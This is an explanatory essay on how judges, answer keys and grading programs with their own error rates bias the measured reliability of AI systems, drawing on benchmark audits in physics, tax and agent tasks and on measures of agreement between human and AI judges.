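If a judge misses 90% of errors, a test of 3,000 outputs provides only as much evidence as a test of 300 with a judge that misses none. A developer who knows that m is 90% can compensate by testing ten times as many outputs. That may be feasible for a chatbot, but it soon becomes impractical for physical systems. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) state that a system needs 3 million failure-free hours to be called "proven in use" at the lowest safety level in industrial standards, and 300 million at the highest. 300 million hours is about 34,000 years of operation, which can be divided among all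 the copies running. If the monitoring missed 90% of failures, establishing the same bound on the failure rate would take 340,000 years.

Kaur's paper also lets us state the loss as weight of evidence. Suppose a harm occurs on either 0.1% of prompts or half that. A clean run of 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 0.77, which is weak evidence for the lower rate. If the judge misses 90% of harmful replies, the multiplier becomes 0.97, so the clean run barely changes the odds.

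For trials that report no harmful effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The first question is about m and the second is about n, which AI developers usually publish.

### Doubt about the miss rate

More testing helps when m is known, but much less when m is in doubt. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992) found this in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, a study of software tests in which some failures go unnoticed. Imperfect detection doesn't necessarily stop testers from establishing a very low failure rate, but it can limit their confidence unless they make very strong assumptions about the detection method. Ammann and colleagues thought such assumptions would seldom hold in practice.

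A judge that might miss every error limits how confident an assessor can become that a system is flawless. Suppose, as an invented example, that the assessor thinks the system is equally likely to be flawless or to err 1% of the time, and that there is a 10% chance the judge can't detect the system's errors. A long test with no reported errors rules out the case in which the system errs and the judge can detect it. This leaves a flawless system, which had an initial probability of 50%, and an erring system whose errors the judge can't detect, which had an initial probability of 5%. The assessor's confidence that the system is flawless rises to 50/55, or about 91%, and stays there however long the test continues. To become more confident, the assessor needs evidence about the judge.

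Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, likewise note that tests may show no failures because the test oracle is faulty. They mainly examine the other assumption behind the rule of three, that the test cases are independent. A self-driving car that meets a sudden change in conditions may make several mistakes in a row, so 1,000 consecutive miles are not 1,000 separate trials. They show that when an assessor doubts independence, a record with no failures can in some scenarios give less confidence than one with a few.

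### Measuring misses on the system's own errors

A judge's miss rate, m, depends on the system being judged, because different systems make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, working without reference answers, caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones, so its miss rate rose from 32% to 83%. Suppose a developer measured m on the weak models, and the judge then rejected none of 3,000 outputs from a strong model. The calculated upper bound on the strong model's error rate would be 0.15%. With the right miss rate, it would be 0.59%, four times as high.

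Judges tend to miss more of strong models' errors, probably because those errors look more convincing. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that solved problems with 15 that judged the solutions. Weak solvers often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to spot. Strong solvers might overlook a case early on but then reason consistently, and the judges tended to accept the result. The judges also accepted more of the strong solvers' correct answers. A stronger system's measured error rate can therefore be lower partly because it makes fewer errors, but also because the judge rejects fewer of its correct answers and misses more of its errors.

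Testers can plant errors on purpose to estimate how many errors reviewers miss. If a team slips 100 wrong dosages into a medical system's answers and the reviewers catch 95, the miss rate for planted errors is about 5%. The reviewers may miss more of the system's own errors, which could be subtler or could follow from a misreading that the reviewers share.

The worst case is when the judge and the system share the same mistakes. If a dosing guideline changed last year and both the answer key and the system still follow the old one, the judge accepts every error of this kind, so m is 100% for these questions. If most of the system's errors are of this kind, the overall miss rate also approaches 100%, and the bound 3/(n(1 − m)) grows until it excludes nothing. The system could give the outdated dose every time, and the run would still show no errors. This overlap is a realistic worry with AI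 judges, since Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found that a model accepts more wrong answers from models whose solutions resemble its own.

The measured error rate depends on how much the system's errors overlap with the answer key's. Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 40 wrong, a true error rate of 4%, while the key is wrong on 50. When both are wrong on the same question, their answers match, so the system's error is not counted. If the two sets of errors are independent, they will overlap on about 2 questions, leaving 38 + 48 = 86 mismatches and a measured error rate of 8.6%. If all 40 of the system's errors are among the key's 50, there are only 10 mismatches, all on questions the system got right, and the measured rate is 1%.

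Medical statisticians see this pattern when they compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect reference. In *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016) show that a useful new test generally looks worse than it is when the two tests' errors are independent. They also show that a tendency to err on the same patients has the opposite effect, and can make the new test look better than it is. Two tests may err together because they have a similar biological basis, or because both detect severe cases more easily than mild ones.

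To measure m properly, then, a developer needs wrong outputs from the system being evaluated, and a good system produces few of them. At a true error rate of 0.1%, somebody would have to check about 100,000 randomly chosen outputs to find 100 wrong ones. The checker also has to be more accurate than the judge. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the human labels are mistaken, the resulting rates describe the judge's agreement with the annotator. If the annotator also follows the old dosing guideline, the judge's misses on those questions are recorded as correct acceptances, and the estimate of m is too low. With trustworthy values of m and f, a developer can rearrange the equation for r to estimate ε.

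### Labelling faults in a stop-sign test

When nobody can measure how much the judge's errors overlap with the system's, a cautious team can assume that the overlap is complete. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) do this in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*. Their assurance case, in effect a safety case, covers a component that tells a car whether camera images show a stop sign. The dangerous failure is a false negative, in which the component misses a sign without signalling doubt.

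The team wants to show, with 99.99% confidence, that this happens on at most 0.2% of images with stop signs. It tests the component on 100,000 such images. A component that fails exactly 0.2% of the time would produce about 200 false negatives, but could produce fewer by luck. Assuming all the labels are right, the team has to see fewer than 149 to reach the required confidence.

Now suppose some are wrong. The component's failures fall into two groups, the ones that the labels reveal and the ones that they hide. A failure can stay hidden only if the label is faulty, so the hidden group can't be larger than the share of faulty labels, which Kläs and colleagues write as $p_{lf}$. In the notation used here,

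$$\varepsilon \le r + p_{lf}$$

The limit r + η also applies here, with labelling faults as the judge's mistakes. If 0.1% of labels are faulty, they use up half of the 0.2% target, and the team has to show that r is at most 0.1%. The acceptable number of false negatives then falls from fewer than 149 to fewer than 64. It falls by more than half because chance variation is larger relative to a smaller count. The team needs a margin of about 51 below an expected 200 false negatives, but halving the expected number to 100 only reduces that margin to about 36.

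Treating every faulty label as a hidden failure is a worst-case assumption, and it may be too pessimistic. If labelling faults were unrelated to the component's failures, the component would fail on only about 0.2% of the mislabelled images. The hidden failures would then amount to two images in a million, which the team could ignore. The worst-case figure is 500 times as large. Kläs and colleagues reject the assumption of independence because the component is often more likely to fail on images that are hard to label correctly. For example, both the annotator and the component may miss a sign behind a branch. The true figure presumably lies between the two, but the team can't work out where from test results scored with the same labels.

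Kläs and colleagues argue that making labelling faults rare enough to neglect would usually cost far more than is reasonable. They therefore object to leaving label quality out of the calculation, which some engineers would justify by arguing that the labels are as good as reasonably practicable.

Other sources of uncertainty also count toward the 0.2% limit. For example, the team tested the component for German roads, but the car might cross into France. If the component has a 0.05% chance of operating outside its intended conditions, and the team assumes that it always fails there, the failure rate measured in the test can be at most about 0.15% with perfect labels and 0.05% with the faulty ones.

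A mechanism that warns the car about doubtful images can recover some of this. In the example, the team can show that the mechanism flags at least 30% of failures, which raises the permitted rate from 0.05% to 0.11%. However, the team measured the 30% on failures that the labels revealed, and the calculation assumes that the mechanism flags failures the labels missed just as often. If it flagged none of the missed failures, the permitted rate would be only about 0.07%.

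The 0.1% is the weakest number in the argument, because Kläs and colleagues assume it for illustration. They suggest estimating it from agreement between annotators or from repeated measurements, but neither method will find a sign that every annotator overlooked. If the team picks out stop-sign images by their labels, that image won't be in the test at all. The result is also sensitive to the estimate. If 0.2% of the labels were faulty, that share would equal the whole target, and the team couldn't meet the target even with no false negatives in a million images.

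## When a system and the answer key disagree, which is wrong?

When an AI system's answer doesn't match the key, the marking script counts an error against the system. That convention did little harm while systems were much less reliable than the people who wrote the keys. With a strong system, a mismatch is often better evidence of a mistake in the key than of a mistake by the system. A team like the one testing stop signs could find some of its faulty labels by checking the mismatches. But if it corrects only those labels, its system will seem better than it is.

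### The odds that the key is at fault

Suppose a test consists of yes-or-no questions. The key is wrong on a share k of them, and the system on a share ε. With only two possible answers, the system and the key disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If their errors are independent, the key is the wrong one on k(1 − ε) of all questions and the system is the wrong one on ε(1 − k). The probability that the key is at fault in a disagreement is therefore

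$$P(\text{key wrong}\mid\text{disagreement})=\frac{k(1-\varepsilon)}{k(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon(1-k)}$$

The table applies this to 10,000 questions and a key that is wrong on 5% of them.

| System's true error rate | Disagreements | Key wrong | System wrong | Chance that the key is at fault | Both wrong, so they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,300 | 400 | 1,900 | 17% | 100 |
| 5% | 950 | 475 | 475 | 50% | 25 |
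| 1% | 590 | 495 | 95 | 84% | 5 |
| 0.2% | 518 | 499 | 19 | 96% | 1 |

The key has the same 500 wrong entries in every row. A weak system makes so many mistakes of its own that a mismatch is only weak evidence of an error in the key. When a system errs 1% of the time, most mismatches come from errors in the key, and the system's measured error rate of 5.9% is almost six times its true rate.

The formula can't show whether the system or the key is right on a particular question, so somebody still has to work out the answer. It also requires ε, and a developer who assumed that ε was 1% could blame the key for five out of six disagreements without checking any of them. An average error rate can mislead too, because a system that errs on 1% of all questions might err on 30% of the hardest ones. If the key is wrong on 5% of those questions, it is at fault in only 11% of the disagreements on them.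 Where a question has more than two possible answers, the system and the key can disagree and both be wrong, so finding a mistake in the key doesn't show that the system was right.

Shared mistakes make a strong system look even better when only disagreements are examined. Suppose that, out of 10,000 questions, the key is wrong on 500 and the system on 100, and that they give the same wrong answer on 80. Those 80 don't appear as disagreements. The disagreements are therefore 420 mistakes in the key and 20 by the system, so the key is at fault in about 95% of them.

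*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses strong models' disagreement with the answer key to find faulty entries. Land and Bikel collected answers from 114 models to nearly 21,000 questions in seven benchmarks. They used item response theory, a method from human exams that estimates each model's ability together with each question's difficulty. More capable models match the key more often on sound questions but tend to match it less often when the key is wrong. For each question, Land and Bikel fitted one curve on which an extremely capable model always matches the key and another on which it never does. They flagged the question if the second curve fitted better.

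Of the 874 questions this method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Excluding subjective questions, 95% of the 200 most suspicious were mislabelled. A much simpler method, ranking questions by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key, reached 91.5%. Counting disagreement among all the models reached only 73.5%, as one would expect if disagreement from stronger models is better evidence of an error in the key.

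These percentages depend on a judge too. To decide which entries were wrong, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 combine the assessments of several strong models. If strong models make the same mistake, they will disagree with a correct key, and this kind of check may confirm the mistake. The method seems good for deciding what to review first, but the 95% figure is a model's judgment rather than an expert's.

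### The physics audit

A team led from Yale did use experts, in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Physicists were finding AI models more capable in their own work than low benchmark scores suggested, so the team had faculty members and graduate researchers check the models' apparent errors on six benchmarks. UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics draw mostly on existing exercises and exams. Experts wrote original questions for CritPt, CMT-Benchmark (on condensed matter theory) and Humanity's Last Exam, whose physics questions the team calls HLE-Physics. Every question is supposed to have one definite final answer, which a system may write in any equivalent form.

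The reviewers gave each case one of three labels:

- A model error means that the question and the reference answer are sound and the model's answer is wrong.
- A grader error means that the model's answer is also right, but the grader rejected it.
- A benchmark error means that the question or the reference answer is defective, for example because the question omits a necessary assumption.

A disagreement counted as a benchmark error whenever the question or the reference was defective, even if other labels also applied, so the model's answer may also have been wrong.

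The table shows the labels, together with the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol before and after the corrections. The scores average several attempts at each question.

| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
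| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| CritPt | 21 | Unknown | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | Unknown | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 | | |

Only 19 of the 308 cases, or 6%, were clear mistakes by the model. One of the grader errors concerned three balls on a smooth table with a rope around them and a fourth ball of weight P resting on top. The question asks for the tension in the rope. GPT-5.6-Sol answered

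$$T=\frac{P}{3\sqrt{6}}$$

and the key has

$$T=\frac{\sqrt{6}}{18}P$$

The model's answer is equal to the key's, because multiplying its top and bottom by √6 gives the key's expression. But PHYBench's grading program, which scores an answer by its "expression edit distance" from the reference, gave the model's answer zero.

Some of the benchmark errors are equally plain. A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron took to reach a detector and offers three possible times, without giving a distance or speed. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the question didn't give enough information to tell, but the answer in the key is 33 nanoseconds. In an HLE-Physics question about the angles between four stars, the reference solution reaches the right algebraic expression and then gets the arithmetic wrong.

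Other cases were harder to classify. On the four benchmarks other than CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, physics PhD students reviewed 250 questions. Two students reviewed 196 of them and gave the same label to 140, or 71%. Most of the 56 disagreements were over whether to blame the benchmark or the grader, but in 22, one student blamed the model and the other didn't. A third student settled all 56. The final count for these benchmarks has only 12 model errors, so settling the disputed cases differently could have changed it considerably. The students also saw the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review, either of which might have swayed them.

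CritPt's official answers are secret, so the reviewers solved the problems themselves. They could use AI tools but had to verify the results, so their solutions may not be entirely independent of the kind of system being tested. GPT-5.6-Sol's published score on all 70 challenges was 32.3%, but on the 56 that the reviewers covered, it matched their answers 82.6% of the time before anyone had repaired a question. Ansari and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from how the answers were marked. A separate audit broadly supports this. Anthropic obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt questions, and its model Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%.

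### The bias of rechecking only disagreements

On the four benchmarks they reviewed, the PhD students saw only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. The model had up to five attempts at each question in HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one in PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics. The audit covered these 250 questions but not the 252 on which the grader had accepted an answer. If the model's answer and the key shared an error on one of those, the audit couldn't have found it.

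Medical researchers call this practice discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. They compare a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one, then give a third test, the resolver, only to patients on whom the first two disagree. The FDA advises manufacturers not to revise their results this way, and explains why with an example of 220 patients. The new and old tests agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. The resolver, here a reference standard, matches the new test in eight of the nine disagreements. Counting those eight as agreements raises the apparent agreement to 219 of 220, or 99.5%, and makes the new test seem wrong about one patient. It is actually wrong about eight, because both tests are wrong about seven other patients, who were never given the resolver.

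A revision of this kind can never count against the new test, because the researchers leave the agreements alone and can only turn disagreements into agreements. The FDA points out that even a coin flip would raise the apparent agreement. If the researchers tossed a coin for each of the nine disagreements, they would typically settle four or five in the new test's favour, and the apparent agreement would rise to about 98% without any new information about the patients.

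In the physics audit, the students found 12 model errors among the 250 rejected answers. If one in 20 of the 252 accepted answers were also wrong, there would be another 12 or 13, which would double the total. The rate is probably lower for questions with long symbolic answers, since two unrelated mistakes will rarely produce the same expression. A wrong answer is more likely to match a wrong key by chance on HLE-Physics's multiple-choice questions. On the older exercises, a model might also repeat a faulty published solution that was in its training data.

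Removing questions can raise a score in much the same way. GPT-5.6-Sol originally scored 47.3% on the 202 HLE-Physics questions, or about 95.5 correct answers. Ansari and colleagues then excluded 86 questions, all of which the model had failed in the audit run, leaving 116. If those 86 had contributed nothing to the original score, deleting them alone would have raised it to 95.5/116, or 82%, whether or not they were faulty. The corrected score was 78.7%. The rise is therefore not further evidence that the excluded questions were faulty, and a sceptic would need to check the reviewers' reasons for excluding them.

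Excluding questions explains much less of the improvement on two of the other benchmarks. By the same calculation, it could have raised the PHYBench score only from 26.5% to 30.5%, and the PRISM-Physics score from 13.0% to 17.6%. Almost all of the improvement must come from the change of grader, since Ansari and colleagues replaced the original grading programs with an AI judge, which can make mistakes of its own. CMT-Benchmark allows a better comparison, because the grader stayed the same and experts reviewed all 50 questions, whatever the model had answered. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 of those and dropped the other. GPT-5.6-Sol's score then rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The repairs required judgement, and spelling out a missing assumption may sometimes make a question easier, but the experts tried not to simplify the physics.

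GPT-5.6-Sol's failures determined which HLE-Physics questions came up for review, so excluding the faulty ones would tend to help it more than a model that had failed on different questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 trailed it by a quarter of a point before the audit and by three points afterwards. The wider gap may reflect a real difference in ability, but the way questions were selected could also have produced some of it.

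Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that their scores before and after correction come from different sets of questions, and may not be strictly comparable even where experts made repairs. They say the model had often solved the excluded questions despite the wrong reference answers, so the exclusions weren't simply the model's failures. That is a fair response to the suspicion that they threw out hard questions, but it doesn't address the accepted answers.

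The remedy is to recheck some agreements as well. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) recommended this for diagnostic tests, and the FDA considers both this and a resolver that is itself a reference standard necessary for unbiased estimates. Suppose the students had also reviewed a random quarter of the accepted questions, 63 of the 252, and found three wrong answers. The best estimate would then be 12 wrong answers among all the accepted questions. Adding the 12 model errors among the rejections gives 24 errors in 502 questions, or 4.8%, whereas counting only the errors among the rejections would give 2.4%.

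Finding no mistakes in a sample of 63 agreements would be only partly reassuring, because by the rule of three the error rate could still be almost 5%, or about 12 wrong answers among the 252. It would also make sense to mix the agreements with the disagreements and hide the grader's verdicts, so that the reviewers couldn't tell which questions they were expected to find fault with.

### Experts correct their own solutions

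A model can also find mistakes in the solutions to new questions that specialists wrote from their own research. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. With access to the web and other tools, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 answers right. Chandra and colleagues had at first counted several more errors, but when they consulted the experts, they found subtle mistakes in the original solutions. Once the experts had corrected these, Astra's answers to those problems were all right.

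The disagreement formula predicts roughly this result. If experts err on 5% of such problems and the system on 2%, the experts alone are wrong in about 70% of the mismatches. The rechecks described by Chandra and colleagues started from Astra's apparent errors, so they could not have revealed cases where Astra matched a mistaken solution.

The form of the answers makes such a match unlikely. Where a problem would otherwise have had a formula as its answer, Chandra and colleagues added numerical values so that the answer is a number, or a list of numbers, that is hard to guess. Two people who make unrelated mistakes will hardly ever get the same answer. They could still match if they both used the same faulty formula, which is possible here because many of the problems adapt a published calculation. Numerical answers also mean that the grader doesn't have to recognise equivalent expressions,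 like the two for the rope's tension. Two of the questions were still ambiguous because they left a convention open, and the final key allows each of the choices that appeared in the systems' answers.

### Faults in other benchmarks

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller reported in 2021 that label errors were widespread in machine learning test sets and could change which model scored higher. Later audits have found the same problem in newer and harder tests. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse published an audit titled "About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong". HLE-Verified, a 2026 revision of that exam, sorts its questions into verified, revised and uncertain, and models' scores rose substantially after the corrections.

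Land and Bikel traced some of the mislabelled questions they found to older data sets, whose errors later benchmark developers had copied along with the questions. Other errors came from mechanical rules for deciding which of two replies is better. In one question about business etiquette in Japan, the reply labelled as better states that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine benchmarks for tasks with written rules, on matters such as tax, bankruptcy and workplace policy. In some experiments, they kept three models' recorded answers fixed and changed only the answer key or the scoring program, so any change in the score had to come from the marking.

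The largest change came from correcting how one benchmark's scoring program handled decimal points. The benchmark tests whether models can calculate how much tax a person owes, and the program is meant to accept answers within about 10% of the key. But it deletes decimal points before reading the number, so when a model answered $259,487.13 and the key was $259,487, the program read the answer as almost $26 million. It also rejected every whole number, including zero, when the correct tax was zero. Correcting both faults raised the three models' accepted answers from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91, and the model that had ranked first fell to last.

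Another tax benchmark had an error in its answer key. One line of a form requires the taxpayer to enter zero if a subtraction gives a negative result, but the program that generated the key kept the negative number. In one case this turned a tax bill of $703 into a refund of $387. Correcting the error changed 27 of the 300 answers and narrowed the gap between two models from 14 cases to 4. Rerunning the faulty program would have reproduced the same answers, so a key can pass that check and still be wrong.

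These faults all made good answers look bad, but Xiao and Cai also found faults that made bad answers look good. In a simulated office task, an agent must tell each manager what some equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai wrote replies that gave the right totals but the wrong answer about the budget, and the benchmark gave them full credit. A scheduling task allows at most one hour between two requests, but the program that checks it applied a 24-hour limit. Another scoring program dropped any question for which it found no answer. When Xiao and Cai counted those questions as failures, one model's score fell from 58.0% to 47.2%.

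An answer key can even make a perfect score impossible for a system that always gives the same answer to the same question. One benchmark asks whether an agent's actions broke a policy, and its test set contains 60 groups of identical questions with conflicting answers. Such a system must disagree with the key at least 61 times in 11,545. The conflicts alone aren't enough to tell which entries are wrong, and Xiao and Cai don't claim to know. They also chose their benchmarks deliberately and used AI models to help with the reading, without involving domain experts, so their findings show what can go wrong but can't establish how often it does.

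Some audits have led researchers to change their rankings or to doubt the benchmark altogether. Text-to-SQL tests require a system to turn an ordinary question into a database query. Jin and colleagues reported in 2026 that correcting the questions and reference queries could change which methods ranked highest. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024 as a more carefully checked set of coding problems, but in 2026 it published two reports on flaws in coding evaluations, one titled "Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities". Test suites can be too lenient as well as too strict. When the developers of the tool UTBoost added tests to the original SWE-bench, they found incorrect solutions that had passed the existing tests.

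### Testing the grader

Developers can find some of these faults before they test any system. The simplest way is to give the grader answers they already know are right or wrong, and check that it accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones. The right answers should come in different forms, because a grader that accepts every answer copied from the key may still reject the same answer written another way. Submitting the tax key to its own scoring program would have revealed the problem with zero but not the one with decimals, since "$259,487" has no decimal point. Each wrong answer should fail only one requirement. Xiao and Cai's budget replies worked because everything the grader looked for was right, and only the decision was wrong.

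Known answers can reveal faults that the developer thought to look for. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) tested whether the checks themselves are good enough by using mutation testing, a software engineering method that puts a defect into a program on purpose to see whether its tests detect it. Chen put defects of seven kinds into three evaluation set-ups and ran eight checks on each. Three of the checks used known answers, and five looked for unwanted changes to the system's data. Together they caught 56 of the 63 combinations of defect and set-up, and raised no alarm on the unaltered version. None caught a grader that matched numbers too leniently, which is worrying because a lenient grader hides errors.

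Chen also describes a real defect in an evaluation based on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers and updates a database. The grader resets the database, carries out the reference solution in it, and compares the outcome with the agent's result. It then leaves the reference solution in place. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own program, which records the agent's result before the reset. But Chen's program ran the grader again after each session ended, when the database already held the right answer. It recorded database passes in 4,194 of 4,320 sessions, but only 2,883 passed when Chen replayed the agents' actions in a clean database. The overall success rate, which also depends on what the agent told the customer, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and a different agent ranked first.

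Rechecking the 126 sessions that failed the database check would not have uncovered the more than 1,300 false passes. Replaying 20 randomly chosen passes would have turned up about six failures on average.

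## How reliable are human and AI judges, and what does their disagreement show?

A developer can test a marking script on answers that experts have already verified. Open-ended work, such as a research plan or a reply to someone in distress, rarely has verified answers, so researchers usually have to measure how often a judge agrees with another judge instead of how accurate it is.

When two judges give different verdicts on an output that has one right verdict, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 10% of such outputs, their error rates add up to at least 10%, so at least one judge is wrong on 5% or more. High agreement doesn't show that error rates are low, because judges can make the same mistakes.

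### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can look impressive when judges hardly agree at all about which outputs are bad. Say that two moderators, Ana and Ben, each check the same 1,000 chatbot replies and each flag 60 as harmful:

| | Ben flags | Ben passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana flags | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Ana passes | 50 | 890 | 940 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

They agree on 900 replies, or 90%. But if each had picked 60 replies at random, they would both have passed about 88.4% of the replies and both flagged about 0.4%, which already makes 88.7% agreement (after rounding). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this problem, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the judges achieve:

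$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance, and negative for agreement below that level. For Ana and Ben it is (0.900 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887), or about 0.11. This describes the verdicts in the table better than the 90% agreement does, because Ben flags only 10 of the 60 items Ana flags.

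A drawback of kappa is that it changes with the share of outputs that are wrong, even if the judges' error rates stay the same. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of wrong outputs and reject 5% of correct ones, and their mistakes are independent. If half the outputs are wrong, the judges agree on 86% of them all and kappa is 0.72. If only 2% are wrong, they agree on 90% and kappa is 0.23. A low kappa on a test with few wrong outputs therefore doesn't show that the judges are worse than a pair with a high kappa on another test.

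A high kappa doesn't show that the judges are right either. Suppose Ana and Ben talk through their differences and then flag the same 60 replies, all of them harmful. Their kappa is now 1. But if the chatbot also gave 40 harmful replies in Welsh, which neither of them can read, they have both missed 40% of the harmful replies. People and models can also make the same mistakes, as GPT-4o and the federal judges apparently did.

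### AI judges and people on the same items

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares AI judges with human annotators on two data sets. On PandaLM, where judges pick the better of two replies, the best AI judge had a kappa of 0.753 with the annotators, while a human annotator had 0.920 with the other annotators. On 200 answers to technical questions, each graded on a three-level scale, the best AI judge had a kappa of 0.620 and the humans had 0.562.

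The second result could mean that the AI judge is more accurate than the people. If people answer yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy and make independent mistakes, two of them will agree 68% of the time (64% when both are right and 4% when both are wrong), while a perfect judge would agree with each of them 80% of the time. But a judge that had learned the annotators' common mistakes could also agree with them more than they agree with each other, and kappa doesn't show which explanation is right.

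Some tests of a judge don't require knowing the right answers. One is to swap the order of two replies and check whether the judge still picks the same one. Yang and colleagues did this on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs chosen to be hard for judges. The smallest model they tested, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, changed its verdict on 32% of pairs, and MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger model, on 14.7%. When the two verdicts on a pair differ, one must be wrong, so even MiniMax-M2.7 has an error rate of at least 7% on these pairs, averaged over the two orders. Padding a reply with harmless filler also affected verdicts, in 55% of cases for the smallest model and about 13% for the MiniMax models.

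No AI judge was best on every data set. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, did best on LLMBar, with 90% accuracy, but other models led on PandaLM and on a sample of user preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' replies. Replacing a MiniMax judge with the next release made no reliable difference on any of the data sets. How well a judge does on one kind of task is therefore only modest evidence of how well it will do on another, and being a newer release is even weaker evidence.

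Research proposals are harder to judge than any of these. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. The best of the 19 models in the original test, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts.

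Guessing would score 50% on average, but with 92 pairs, luck can move a guesser's score by about ten points either way. Some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs, so the benchmark provides less information than 92 separate comparisons would. Fable 5 may have some ability to predict the researchers' choices, but the evidence is weak. It reached 60% only at its highest reasoning setting and scored 48% at a low one. None of the other models clearly beat guessing.

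The 77% for experts describes how well they agree on the clearest cases, because Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. For an arbitrary pair, the researchers' agreement was close to chance. When they had scored the proposals alone, the preferences of one matched those of another 53% of the time. Discussion by itself didn't help, and the overall figure afterwards was 49%. Agreement rose to 68% only among preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion, and that figure rests on 65 comparisons.

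It is also a measure of agreement, although Baig and colleagues call it accuracy. Anthropic explains that for the tasks that are hardest to verify, human judgement has to serve as the ground truth. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better. If two researchers disagree on 23% of pairs, their average accuracy can't be above 88.5%. If they are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, with accuracy a, then

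$$a^2+(1-a)^2=0.77$$

which gives a ≈ 87%. Independence is thus close to the most flattering assumption available. If the researchers share mistakes, their accuracy could be far lower, and a model that disagreed with them might be right. These researchers all came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, so some shared mistakes would not be surprising.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had the resources to reach a considered opinion. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and said that Fable 5 had no web search and used few tokens. The ten-minute estimate matches the schedule, which allowed 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for every 15 proposals. If the right answer is what an ideal judge would decide after reading the literature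 and thinking for a week, nobody has measured how close the researchers' quick preferences come to it.

### Why judges disagree

Judges may disagree because one of them was careless, because the standard is unclear, or because the question has no single right verdict. These causes call for different remedies. A careless judge gets some verdicts wrong, but when there is no single right verdict, as with the wedding toasts, two judges can disagree without either making a mistake.

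Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and used an AI model to sort the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one didn't know of relevant earlier work. Confusing text accounted for 6%, and uncertainty about how far the proposals answered the question accounted for 5%. In 21%, the researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success, and these disagreements may have no right verdict.

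The largest group, at 23%, fits none of the three causes. In these cases the researchers made different predictions, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new situations or how future AI systems would behave. Such questions have right answers, but nobody knows them yet. An experiment might settle them, but more careful reading or a better rubric won't. The remaining 19% had various other causes.

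The simplest way to check for carelessness is to have the same judge score the same reply more than once. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had AI judges score each reply ten times, using a setting that lets a model's output vary. One score in five, and often more, differed from the judge's most frequent score. Averaging several scores reduces this noise but does not correct a systematic error.

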